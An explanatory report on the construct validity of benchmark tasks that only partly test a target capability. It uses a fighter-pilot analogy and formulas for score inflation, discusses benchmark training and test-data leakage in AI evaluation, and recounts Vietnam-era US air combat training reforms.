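# Construct validity of benchmark tasks that only partly test the target capability

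## What a benchmark score claims, and what a partial match is

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. People use benchmarks to say how good a person, or more often now an AI system, is at something they care about, but the tasks are seldom that thing itself. Suppose a fighter pilot wins nine of ten practice fights against squadron mates who fly the same type of aircraft as she does, and her squadron records her as proficient in air combat. The enemy her air force expects her to meet flies a smaller aircraft that turns more tightly, and uses different tactics. Some of what helped her win, such as keeping sight of the other aircraft and not wasting speed, will also help against this enemy, but some of it may not. Nobody can tell from the record how much carries over, because it includes no fights against that kind of opponent. Developers face the same problem when they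 call a software agent good at air combat because it beat a scripted opponent in a flight simulator.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the ability its users have in mind. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and intelligence, and researchers who evaluate AI systems have since adopted it.

### Phenomenon, task, metric and claim

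*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the task is what the model has to do, and the metric turns the model's answers into a number. People then use that number to make a claim about the phenomenon.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon, which this report calls the target capability and psychologists call the construct, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short free answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when an answer agrees with the stored one. For the pilot, the target capability is winning against the expected enemy, the task is a fight with a squadron mate, the metric is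 the share of fights won, and the claim is the entry in her file.

A score can support a narrow claim without supporting a broader one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are less satisfied when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". GSM8K's creators say its difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension, and the problems also require arithmetic, so a model whose score rises may have improved at reading comprehension, arithmetic or reasoning. Models also do significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some models' training data included the original ones.

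Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability is an inference, because it presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means. They contrast language models with a program that detects a rare disease. That program has a clear purpose, which is to find the disease where it is present and avoid false alarms in the population where doctors will use it. This purpose determines the choice of metric and rules out plain accuracy, because a program that never reported the disease would still be right about most patients. Language models have no such single purpose. A question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, may draw on factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher average doesn't show which of them improved.

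Someone has to define the target capability before anyone can ask whether a task matches it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) borrows a scheme from Wallach and colleagues that distinguishes a background concept, a systematised concept, the measuring instrument and the resulting measurements. The background concept is the loose set of meanings that different people give a word. Software engineers may ask about a model's mathematical ability because they need accurate results in one application, while cognitive scientists may ask to compare the model with human thinking. The systematised concept is the definition that one of these groups settles on for its purpose. For example, "combat proficiency" is a background concept, which a squadron might systematise as "winning at close range against this type of aircraft, flown by these tactics, with the weapons both sides would carry".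 The squadron needs that definition to check whether ten fights among its own members were the right test.

### Construct validity and its two faults

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for psychologists who often had no agreed standard to check a test against. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Validation is simpler when a standard exists. An employer who cares only about output on the job can correlate test scores with output, even if the test consists of manipulating blocks. An examiner with a complete list of the words pupils should be able to spell can draw a sample from it. Construct validation is for cases where neither an outside measure nor a defined pool of tasks is adequate to define the quality being tested. Skill in air combat is such a case most of the time, because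 an air force at peace has no combat results to correlate with test scores.

In their main example, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed an examination. Using X only to predict sweating needs no further defence. But anyone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider a rival explanation, that X might measure academic ambition and ambitious students sweat at bad marks. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation. The positive correlations are what one would expect of a measure of anxiety, and the lack of correlation with the other variables is evidence against ambition. The pilot's nine wins over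 squadron mates also have a rival explanation. She may be good at air combat, or she may be good at fighting aircraft that handle like her own.

Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, unified the separate kinds of validity under construct validity and insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Shepard (2016) concludes that researchers should therefore organise validation around particular uses. For example, a record of practice fights might be good evidence for deciding which pilots need more flying hours but poor evidence for deciding which are ready for war.

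Messick describes two ways for an interpretation to go wrong:

- Construct underrepresentation: the test is too narrow and leaves out part of what the construct includes. A driving test in an empty car park covers steering and braking and leaves out other traffic.
- Construct-irrelevant variance: scores differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the construct. In a sight-reading exercise, a musician who happens to have drilled the piece beforehand plays it well, and the examiner learns little about her sight-reading.

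The musician's case is an example of irrelevant easiness, which raises a score. Irrelevant difficulty lowers it, as when a history exam is worded so densely that poor readers miss questions whose answers they know. Which features are irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas looks like contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of the broader "mathematical power" that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics adopted as its standard.

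He also holds that every assessment has both faults. If so, finding one of them in a benchmark is not by itself a reason to discard it. Branford and Kraft are harsher, citing the review by Bean and colleagues to conclude that a systematic lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many AI benchmarks largely useless and misleading. This conclusion seems hasty, because a benchmark whose makers never justified it may still measure what people take it to measure. GSM8K has gaps on the reviewers' checklist, such as the lack of a published error analysis, and still comes out as generally valid for its narrow claim. Missing evidence is a reason to withhold a benchmark's claim until someone has checked its validity.

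### The chain from performance to the real task

A claim is easier to examine with a list of the steps it depends on. In 1999, the measurement researcher Michael Kane, with Terence Crooks and Allan Cohen, described the argument behind a performance test as a chain of inferences. For the pilot, the inferences are as follows.

1. From the performance to a score. The judges of her fights must have recorded the wins correctly and by a sensible rule.
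2. From the score to the whole set of such tasks. Ten fights are a sample, and her squadron has to suppose that she would win about as often on other days and against other squadron mates.
3. From the whole set of such tasks to the real task. Her squadron has to suppose that a pilot who wins this often against squadron mates would win about as often against the enemy.

Lane (1999) quotes the advice of Kane and his co-authors to attend most to the weakest part, because "the overall argument is only as strong as its weakest link". With a partial match the weak link is the third, and work on the other two does nothing for it. A little algebra shows why. Write $S$ for the observed score, $U$ for the average that the same pilot or system would get over all tasks of the kind in the test, and $T$ for its success rate on representative tasks, meaning tasks whose demands, conditions and standard of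 success are those of the target. The overstatement is the score minus that success rate, and it splits in two:

$$S - T = (S - U) + (U - T)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot won 90% of her ten fights, would win 80% of such fights in the long run, and would win 50% against the enemy. Her score overstates her win rate against the enemy by 40 percentage points. Ten of these come from luck in a small sample, which belongs to the second link, and thirty come from the difference between squadron mates and the enemy. If she flies a thousand more fights against squadron mates, $S$ will settle close to $U$, but the thirty points will remain, and her squadron will be more confident in a score that still overstates how well she would do against the enemy.

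Jo and Wilson make a related point about the statistics of AI evaluation. Nearly all current evaluations report a simple average, which amounts to adopting classical test theory, the oldest model of test scores. That theory writes an observed score as a true score plus an error, $\phi = \theta + \epsilon$, where the error averages zero and does not depend on ability. Averaging over many questions then recovers $\theta$. They argue that AI systems break the assumption, because performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, with settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), and with the surrounding context. Their amended version for a question $i$ is

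$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

with one term each for phrasing, settings and context. An evaluator who runs every question under the same favourable settings adds the same $r(h)$ to every result, and no number of further questions will average it away. If those settings differ from the ones in real use, part of $U - T$ comes from there.

### Where a match can be partial

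A task partly matches the target capability when it shares only some of the capability's demands, or when a system can pass it without having the capability. The cognitive diagnostic model, another of the models that Jo and Wilson describe, makes this fairly exact. It treats capability as a list of separate skills and specifies which of them each question requires. In its stricter form, a test-taker who has all the required skills answers question $i$ correctly with probability $1 - s_i$, where $s_i$ is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks any of them still succeeds with probability $g_i$, by a guess or a shortcut. A match is partial when the task requires only some of the target's skills, or when $g_i$ is high.

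There are four places to look for the shortfall.

- The opponent. The pilot's squadron mates do not fly like the enemy, and a scripted opponent in a simulator may repeat manoeuvres that no human enemy would. An opponent unlike the one that the trainee or system can expect to face is an unrepresentative opponent. Many benchmarks have no opponent at all, and for them this question falls away.
- The standard of success. GSM8K is about multi-step reasoning, but exact match looks only at the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number by a wrong route gets full credit. A grader that checks half of a software repair has the same defect.
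- The conditions. WebShop, one of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, sets models shopping tasks that came from real people, and the models carry them out on a mock website.
- The coverage. Candidates sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, and its authors pick numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. As Bean and colleagues point out, results on such problems would not predict how a language model does with larger numbers, where these models struggle.

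A shortfall in the standard of success could also count against the first link of Kane's chain, from performance to score, because the scoring rule is bad. It is usually clearer to treat the grader as part of the task. The score then correctly measures how often a system satisfies the grader, but satisfying the grader may not amount to doing the job.

Whether a feature of a test is a shortfall depends on the target. The model in the GSM8K paper had a calculator, which removes an irrelevant difficulty if the target is reasoning through word problems, but makes the test easier than the real task if the target is doing sums unaided. A poor resemblance to the real task isn't always harmful either. The employer's block test looks nothing like the work, but he can keep using it if the scores predict output. A partial match means that the third link needs its own evidence, which can sometimes be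 found.

### Two senses of "dissimilar"

The word "dissimilar" is confusing here because it has an established and almost opposite meaning in air combat. In dissimilar air combat training (DACT), pilots practice against aircraft unlike their own, which instructors choose for their resemblance to the enemy's. American air services adopted it because their pilots were practicing too much against their own types of aircraft. "Dissimilar" compares the practice opponent with the trainee's aircraft, whereas the fault discussed here is that the practice opponent poorly resembles the expected enemy.

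An opponent can be similar or dissimilar to the pilot, and either kind may or may not be representative of the enemy. The pilot's squadron mates are similar to her but unrepresentative of the enemy. If her air force brings in small, tight-turning jets and briefs their pilots on enemy tactics, she gets opponents that are dissimilar and far more representative. If the enemy had bought the same fighter as hers, her squadron mates would be flying the right aircraft, though perhaps with the wrong tactics, and the small jets would be the worse choice. A slow transport aircraft would be dissimilar, but practice against it would be close to useless for a pilot who expects to meet fighters. A squadron that gives credit for "dissimilar" fights therefore has to say which enemy the other aircraft stands in for and how closely it flies like that enemy.

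## How partly matching tasks inflate a score

### The size of the overstatement

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pilot now fights 20 practice engagements, 14 against squadron mates and 6 against small, tight-turning jets whose pilots use the enemy's tactics. She wins 13 of the 14 and 2 of the 6. The squadron gives every win the same credit, so her record is 15 wins in 20, or 75%. Her win rate against the opponents that resemble the enemy is 33%.

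A short formula gives the difference. Let $w$ be the share of tasks that are representative, $p$ the success rate on them, and $q$ the success rate on the rest, which match the target only in part. If every task carries the same credit, the score is

$$S = wp + (1-w)q$$

and the overstatement is

$$S - p = wp + (1-w)q - p = (1-w)(q-p)$$

The inflation is the share of partly matching tasks multiplied by how much more often this pilot or system succeeds on them than on the other tasks. For the pilot, it is 0.70 × (0.93 − 0.33), or about 42 percentage points. This is only an estimate, because luck affects both of her observed rates. If $p$ and $q$ are long-run rates, the formula gives the part of the error that would remain however many more engagements she fought in the same mixture.

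The overstatement is large only when both the share of partly matching tasks and the gap between the two rates are large. If squadron mates had made up a tenth of her engagements, the same gap would have added 6 points to her score. If they had made up seven tenths but her win rate against them had been only 5 points higher, they would have added 3.5 points.

Nobody can work out the two win rates from the total score alone. If she scored 75% and 30% of the engagements were representative, she could have won anywhere from 17% of the representative ones (if she beat her squadron mates every time) to all of them. The squadron can avoid the problem by recording the two rates separately.

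Survey statisticians use a formula with the same structure for people a survey misses. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), a paper about Uruguay's 2023 census, expresses the error in an average as the share of people missed times the difference between the averages for the people counted and the people missed. This version suits construct underrepresentation, where every task is sound but the test omits part of the target. Suppose 40% of the expected fights would happen at night, but the pilot practices only by day, and she would win 60% of fights by day and 30% at night. Her daytime score then overstates her overall success rate by 0.40 × (60 − 30), or 12 percentage points. If a benchmark contains both errors, they add up.

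### Why designers still use such tasks

The squadron could count only the six representative engagements, but the 95% confidence interval for two wins in six runs from about 10% to 70%. The pilot could be one who would nearly always lose to the enemy or one who would usually win. This interval uses Wilson's method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends, among others, for small samples. The textbook method, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give −4% to 71%. In the paper's simulations, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The pilot would need roughly 85 representative engagements to bring the margin down to ten points either way.

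Representative tasks also tend to be more expensive. Bowyer and colleagues observe that language-model benchmarks with thousands of questions mostly consist of fairly simple tasks that do not represent practical use, while more representative benchmarks often have tens or hundreds of questions. CUAD, a benchmark for understanding contracts, contains 510 documents, which law students and attorneys labelled and reviewed at an estimated cost of $2 million.

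Good statistical habits can even encourage mixing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for small AI evaluations that reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items. Under this sensible precaution, the squadron would get an interval for all twenty together but none for the six engagements or the 14 separately. The pooled Wilson interval runs from about 53% to 89%, which is narrower than the interval for the six and excludes 33%.

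### How much weight the other tasks deserve

The 14 engagements against squadron mates contain some information about how the pilot would do against the enemy, so ignoring them is wasteful. But counting them equally gives them far too much weight, 70% of the total. A standard result in statistics gives the best weight, which lies between 0 and 70%.

Call the weight on the partly matching result $a$, so that the combined estimate is $(1-a)\hat{p} + a\hat{q}$, where the hats mark observed rates. Write $v_1$ for the variance of the representative result, meaning how much it would vary by luck if she repeated the same engagements, and $v_2$ for the variance of the partly matching result. The bias $b$ is the true gap $q - p$. A common measure of how far an estimate tends to be from the truth is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the two. If the two results are independent,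 it is

$$\text{MSE}(a) = (1-a)^2 v_1 + a^2 (v_2 + b^2)$$

The first term is the luck that remains in the representative result. The second is the price of using the other one, which brings in its own luck and its bias. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $(1-a)v_1 = a(v_2 + b^2)$, and therefore

$$a^* = \frac{v_1}{v_1 + v_2 + b^2}$$

In *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026) derive this formula for companies that want to use old experiments on related products to improve the estimate from a new one. They also prove that the best weight reduces the error however large the bias is, if the bias and the variances are known. The reduction is $v_1^2/(v_1+v_2+b^2)$, so it shrinks quickly as the bias grows.

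For the pilot, $v_1$ is (1/3 × 2/3)/6, or about 0.037, and $v_2$ is about 0.005. If we provisionally use the observed gap of 60 points as the bias, $b^2$ is about 0.354. The weight is then about 9%, and the combined estimate is 39%. The typical error (root mean squared error) is 18 points, compared with 19 using the six engagements alone and 42 giving all twenty equal credit.

*Missing data as data*, an article on crowdsourced data, defines effective sample size as the size of the simple random sample that would give the same mean squared error. By that measure, and with the same figures, the pilot's 14 engagements against squadron mates are worth about 0.6 of one representative engagement. Even an unlimited number of them would be worth hardly any more, because nearly all of the error at 14 already comes from the bias.

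Vaccination surveys show the same problem at full scale, and their errors can be measured against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that two surveys, with about 250,000 and 75,000 responses a week, overestimated how many American adults had received a first dose. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median sample of 25,000 was off by 37% on average, while one with a median sample of 2,700 and a more careful design was off by 14%.

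### Where the bias has to come from

The calculation above cheated by taking $b$ from the pilot's own twenty engagements. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, explain why this is a poor source. The natural estimate of the bias is $\hat{q} - \hat{p}$, and for independent results its variance is $v_1 + v_2$, which is at least as large as $v_1$. The squadron would therefore have to estimate the bias from data that are too thin to estimate $p$, which was the reason for wanting help in the first place. Here the observed gap of 60 points has a standard error of about 20 points, so the true gap could easily be 30 or 80. The choice makes a great difference to the answer:

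| Assumed bias | Weight on the 14 engagements | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 89% | 86% |
| 20 points | 45% | 60% |
| 40 points | 18% | 44% |
| 60 points | 9% | 39% |

Oberst and colleagues also show that every method of combining has a bias threshold beyond which it does worse than the unbiased result alone. In one of their simulations, a method that estimates the bias from the same data stopped helping once the true bias passed about two standard errors of the unbiased result. Most of the methods they compared did worst between three and five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to detect. If that roughly carries over to six engagements, with a standard error of 19 points, a true gap of 60 points is in the harmful range. With the pilot's variances, giving every engagement the same credit would beat using the six alone only while the true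 gap stayed below about 25 points. A squadron with strong reasons to think its own aircraft are nearly as hard to beat as the enemy's could therefore defend its 75% as an estimate.

Those reasons have to come from outside the score. The squadron might have records of other pilots who fought both kinds of opponent, or combat results from an allied air force. Without such evidence, it can still put the largest plausible gap into the formula as $b$, which gives the weight with the smallest worst-case error. Pollsters have a similar problem when they don't know how the people who refused to answer would have voted. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) proposes that they assume a maximum difference between those people and the ones who answered, and report the worst error compatible with it.

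If the squadron knew the bias exactly, including its direction, it would do better to subtract it from $\hat{q}$ than to reduce the weight. Arawjo uses this approach for AI evaluations in which a language model grades the answers. The model grades every answer and people grade a small subset. The evaluator estimates the model's bias from the difference between the two sets of grades on that subset, then subtracts it from the model's other grades. This works well because both grades are for the same answers, so much of the variation between answers cancels out. The squadron's fights are not paired in this way, since a fight with a squadron mate and a fight with a different opponent are separate events.

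### Wins as evidence

The pilot's commander may only want to know whether she is capable of facing the enemy, not how often she would win. A win is evidence of that to the extent that capable pilots win more often than incapable ones. Suppose that capable pilots win 95% of engagements against squadron mates and incapable pilots win 80%. By Bayes' rule, each win multiplies the odds that she is capable by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and ten wins multiply them by $(0.95/0.80)^{10}$, or about 5.6. Now suppose that capable pilots win 70% of engagements against a representative opponent and incapable pilots win 10%. One win then multiplies the odds by 7, more than the ten wins against squadron mates combined.

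In the model that Jo and Wilson describe, with slip probability $s$ and guess probability $g$, a success multiplies the odds of capability by $(1-s)/g$. This factor approaches 1 as $g$ approaches $1-s$, and at 1 even a thousand successes would provide no evidence of capability. A failure multiplies the odds by $s/(1-g)$. For the easy engagements that is 0.05/0.20, so a single loss to a squadron mate divides the odds by four and cancels about eight wins. An easy task can therefore help identify those who lack the capability, even though passing it is weak evidence of having it.

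The pilot's full record is modest evidence by this measure. Her 13 wins and one loss against squadron mates multiply the odds by about 2.3, and her two wins and four losses against the representative opponents multiply them by $7^2 \times (1/3)^4$, or about 0.6. The combined factor is about 1.4, so a commander who began with even odds would end at about 58%. If he treated all twenty engagements as representative, her 15 wins and five losses would raise the odds to nearly twenty billion to one.

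This argument works only if the commander knows roughly how often incapable pilots win easy engagements. If they won 90% of them instead of 80%, ten wins would multiply the odds by 1.7 instead of 5.6. The results also have to be independent once he knows whether she is capable. Ten wins over the same squadron mate, whose habits she has learned, are weaker evidence than ten wins over different people. Rating systems for games make a similar adjustment by giving more credit for beating a stronger opponent.

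### When a score does not overstate

The formula $(1-w)(q-p)$ is zero when every task is representative, and also when $q$ equals $p$. If a squadron mate flying the wrong aircraft happens to be exactly as hard to beat as the enemy, the pilot's score is right even though the task is wrong. But $q$ and $p$ have to be equal for the particular pilot or system being tested. The gap between them may be very different for a pilot who relies on turning tightly and one who relies on speed, so evidence that $q$ and $p$ agree for one pilot doesn't show that they agree for the other.

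When only the order of candidates matters, an inflated score is still useful if the overstatement is the same for everyone. A squadron could use it to choose its best four pilots. If the overstatement differs between candidates, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose 30% of the tasks are representative, and one pilot would win 50% of the representative engagements and 70% of the others, while a second would win 40% and 95%. The first pilot is better against the enemy but scores 64%, while the second scores about 79%. In general, if $w$ is the share of tasks that are representative, the order reverses when $(1-w)$ times the weaker candidate's lead on the partly matching tasks exceeds $w$ times the stronger candidate's lead on the representative ones.

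*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with an assigned capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, the rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks for different capabilities as between benchmarks for the same one. This agreement supports a rough order of models from good to bad, but it makes it harder to tell which model reasons best, because a reasoning benchmark may be ranking models by something that helps with every task. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests that this might be model size, which predicts performance so strongly that the usual statistical methods for extracting capabilities from scores tend to recover size instead.

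Rankings can also change when the standard of success changes. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can make existing programs run faster, and its score depends on the size of the speed-up. GPT-6.1 Terra produced correct programs on all 32 tasks but scored 37.9%, while Kimi K3 was correct on 28 and scored 42.5%. Ranking the two by correctness would reverse their order. Each agent ran only once per task, though, so differences of a few points could be luck.

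### When a score understates

If the partly matching tasks are harder than the real one, $q - p$ is negative and the score is too low. Suppose a pilot would beat the enemy 70% of the time. If she spends 70% of her practice against expert instructors and beats them 40% of the time, her expected score is 49%. Irrelevant difficulty, in Messick's sense, also lowers the score. Kearns lists labeling errors among the faults of language-model benchmarks, and a model loses a point when it correctly answers a mislabeled question.

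*Accelerate Bench* is a more debatable case. The provider's safety classifiers (software that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous) stopped three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 because of cybersecurity or biology content, and the evaluators counted those runs as failures. The agent scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks, or about 59% over all 32 if a failure earns zero. The lower figure understates how well the model can speed up programs, but a customer who would face the same classifiers at work might find it more accurate.

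When a test has several kinds of partly matching task, some can raise the score while others lower it. If $w_k$ is the share of tasks of kind $k$ and $q_k$ is the success rate on them, the net overstatement is the sum of $w_k(q_k - p)$ over all the kinds. The effects of easy squadron mates and expert instructors might cancel out and leave a score that is accurate by chance, but changing the mixture of tasks could make it wrong.

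### Training on the tasks

The gap between $q$ and $p$ can change. Once a score matters, people practice for the benchmark's tasks, and practice usually helps most with the tasks practiced. Suppose that 30% of a benchmark is representative, and that a system succeeds on 40% of those tasks and 70% of the others. Its score is 61%, which overstates its success rate on the target by 21 points. After training aimed at the benchmark, it succeeds on 45% and 95%. Its score rises by 19 points to 80%, but its success rate on the target rises by only 5 points, so the overstatement grows to 35 points. Schools that drill pupils for a particular exam get similarly inflated scores. For coding agents, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites evidence that gains on one coding task may not transfer to related tasks.

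*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a language model's benchmark score can be inflated. In benchmaxxing, developers optimise for a benchmark without using its test questions, for example by generating similar ones or tuning the model to the answer format. In benchleaking, the test questions get into the training data, so the model can recall the answers.

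One study looked for benchmaxxing, or training aimed at a benchmark's tasks, by running two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are probably not all due to such training, because the alterations may have made some tasks harder for any programmer. The drop for a model never trained for the original tasks would measure that added difficulty.

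The evidence for benchleaking is more direct. Qin and colleagues gave models without chat training a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out further test questions and their answers in order, though none of these had appeared in its input. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, together with the reference solutions. To see how much the leaks could matter, Qin and colleagues rescored four models on 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any leaked question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.2, the highest of the four, to 68.6, the lowest.

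This correction is severe because it counts every leaked problem as a failure, though a model might have solved some of them anyway. On HumanEval, the same model's score falls from 100% to 3.7%, even though it solved every problem that had not leaked, because those were only about 4% of the set. The corrected score is therefore a lower limit on what the model could do without the leaks, and the original score is an upper limit. For HumanEval, the two limits are so far apart that only new problems could show how well the model programs.

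Leaks also probably affect some questions more than others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, while hard questions written by specialists circulate less. If so, the hard questions that have not leaked are the ones that still provide information about capability, but averaging over the whole benchmark obscures their results.

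## Fighter pilots trained against the wrong opponents

American fighter squadrons in the 1960s resembled the squadron that judges its pilots by their wins over each other. Their crews practiced mostly against their own types of aircraft, and when they began fighting Soviet-built MiGs over North Vietnam in April 1965, they did much worse than the Air Force and the Navy expected. Both services eventually introduced dissimilar air combat training, in which crews practice against different types of aircraft. The Navy's later success is the best-known evidence that representative opponents matter.

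### What crews practiced and what they met

*Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) describes how little the Air Force prepared its pilots for this kind of fighting. Between 1954 and 1962, the standard six-month training period included more than 100 air-to-ground missions but only six air-to-air missions. For safety, Tactical Air Command, which trained the fighter force, strictly limited how hard pilots could manoeuvre and let them practise only against similar aircraft. The Air Force had cut its aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 by 1965 and did not want them to rise again.

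The main fighter of both services was the F-4 Phantom, a two-seat aircraft the Navy had originally wanted for fleet defense. It was fast and had a powerful radar, but it did not turn as well as a MiG, the early versions had no gun, and its engines usually left a trail of smoke. A crew that practiced against another F-4 therefore faced an opponent that was easy to see and could not out-turn it.

Over North Vietnam, American crews met two different opponents. The MiG-17 was old and carried guns, but it turned tightly, and its pilots circled at low altitude to lure F-4s into slow, turning fights. The MiG-21 was about as good as the best American fighters and carried two heat-seeking missiles. From 1967, ground controllers guided MiG-21 pilots at low altitude to a position behind an American formation. The pilots then climbed, made one fast pass and often fired before the Americans had seen them.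 Between August 1967 and February 1968, the United States lost 18 aircraft to MiG-21s, while its fighters shot down five of them.

The services had also tested their missiles against the wrong opponents. Operational tests predicted a 71% hit rate for the radar-guided Sparrow. During Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that lasted until 1968, crews fired about 330 Sparrows, and fewer than 9% scored kills. Not every hit is a kill, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Almost all the test targets were drones that flew straight at high altitude, many with artificially strengthened radar echoes. When a missile failed, testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test rather than the design.

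### The Red Baron interviews

In 1966, the Defense Department asked for a study of these encounters, code-named Red Baron. The Institute for Defense Analyses did the first study with a team that included officers from several services, though people often describe Red Baron as an Air Force project. The study's main purpose was to choose research programs for future fighters. Its first volume, *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), explains the method.

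American aircraft carried no recording devices, so the team relied mainly on memory. Two interviewers, one of them an experienced military pilot, met one crew member at a time and promised him anonymity. He first described the whole flight without interruption. The interviewers then traced the aircraft's paths on transparent paper over a map, stopping at each important moment to ask where everyone was, what he did and why. They divided the fight by events because crews remembered the order of events well but had little idea how long anything had taken. Some interviews took place days after the fight and others more than a year later.

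Zumwalt (2015), an Air Force fighter pilot, writes in the thesis *Lonely Skies* that the study was based on over 400 interviews and 78 reconstructed engagements. The study team itself counted 331 interviews and 37 written accounts. The interviews covered 164 of the 248 encounters the team had identified before March 1967. The 78 engagements are the events in the study's first volume. Most involved F-4s, and in roughly a third of the 78, crews only saw an aircraft or picked it up on radar.

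Crews told the interviewers that they had not practiced against opponents that looked or acted like the enemy, or at the low altitudes where most of the fights took place. As a result, according to Zumwalt, pilots often reacted wrongly and lost an advantage or failed to gain one. Torch, an Air Force training magazine, lists three findings from Red Baron:

- Crews with many kinds of mission seldom had a chance to master air combat.
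- Those who were shot down rarely saw their attacker.
- Few had any experience against small, highly manoeuvrable fighters before they went to war.

The recommendation was practice against captured enemy aircraft or "realistic substitutes".

The interviews are good evidence of what crews had practiced and what surprised them, but weaker evidence of how many fights better practice would have won. The team had no comparison group of better-trained crews and could not interview anyone who had died or was in a North Vietnamese prison. The finding about unseen attackers also points to a separate problem, since skill at turning does not help a crew that never sees the MiG. The Air Force concluded that its problems were largely technical. It worked on warning systems, guns and missiles, and left its training much as it was until the war was nearly over.

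### The Ault Report

The Navy's results worsened in the spring of 1968, and the head of the service ordered Captain Frank Ault to find out why. His team followed the missiles from the factory to the moment of firing and published its findings as the Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report. It estimated that each attempt to fire a missile in combat had about a one in ten chance of a kill.

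For the Sparrow, the team broke this chance into four stages. The missile and the aircraft's control system have to work, the missile has to fire, the crew has to launch it properly, and the fuze has to set it off near the target. The overall chance is the product of the chances of each stage.

| Stage | Tests of new missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and control system work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
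| Missile fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew launches properly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All four | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Crews launched properly 96% of the time in fleet firings but only 68% of the time in combat, so the fleet firings overstated their skill. But if they had reached 96% in combat too, the overall chance of success would have risen only from 13% to about 18%, so most of the difference between 57% and 13% came from the equipment.

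The equipment was also designed for use against a large bomber flying straight at high altitude, and the aircraft's computer calculated when to fire at such a target. Against a fighter turning at low altitude, crews had to judge by eye whether they were inside the missile's envelope, the region from which it can reach its target. On an instrumented range in California, experienced fighter pilots took about half of their simulated shots from outside the envelope. Ault's team thought that much of the Navy's recent air combat practice had been wasted because it did not teach crews to recognise the envelope at low altitude.

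The team wanted an instrumented range on each coast, more missiles for practice, better target drones and an advanced fighter weapons school at Miramar, near San Diego. None of the main report's 15 recommendations on aircrew training was to use aircraft unlike the Navy's own. Ault's school and training against dissimilar opponents were therefore separate ideas, though some accounts credit the Navy's recovery to both.

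### Substitute enemies

The Navy opened the school, known as TOPGUN, in late 1968, and its first class graduated in April 1969. Instructors imitated the MiG-17 by flying the A-4 Skyhawk, a small attack aircraft that turns tightly. For the MiG-21 they flew small supersonic jets, first the T-38 trainer and later the F-5. Graduates returned to their squadrons to teach what they had learned, and by mid-1972 there were more than 200 of them.

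The Air Force followed in October 1972 with its first aggressor squadron, a unit that flies as the enemy. It was based at Nellis in Nevada and also began with T-38s. Meanwhile, the Navy was building the instrumented ranges that Ault had wanted, which record each aircraft's position so that instructors can check a claimed shot instead of arguing about it from memory. Oberle (1974), in *An Air Combat Maneuver Conversion Model*, developed a way to analyse fights on such ranges. His employer, the Center for Naval Analyses, suggested that the method might also help to assess crews and choose aircraft to simulate the threat.

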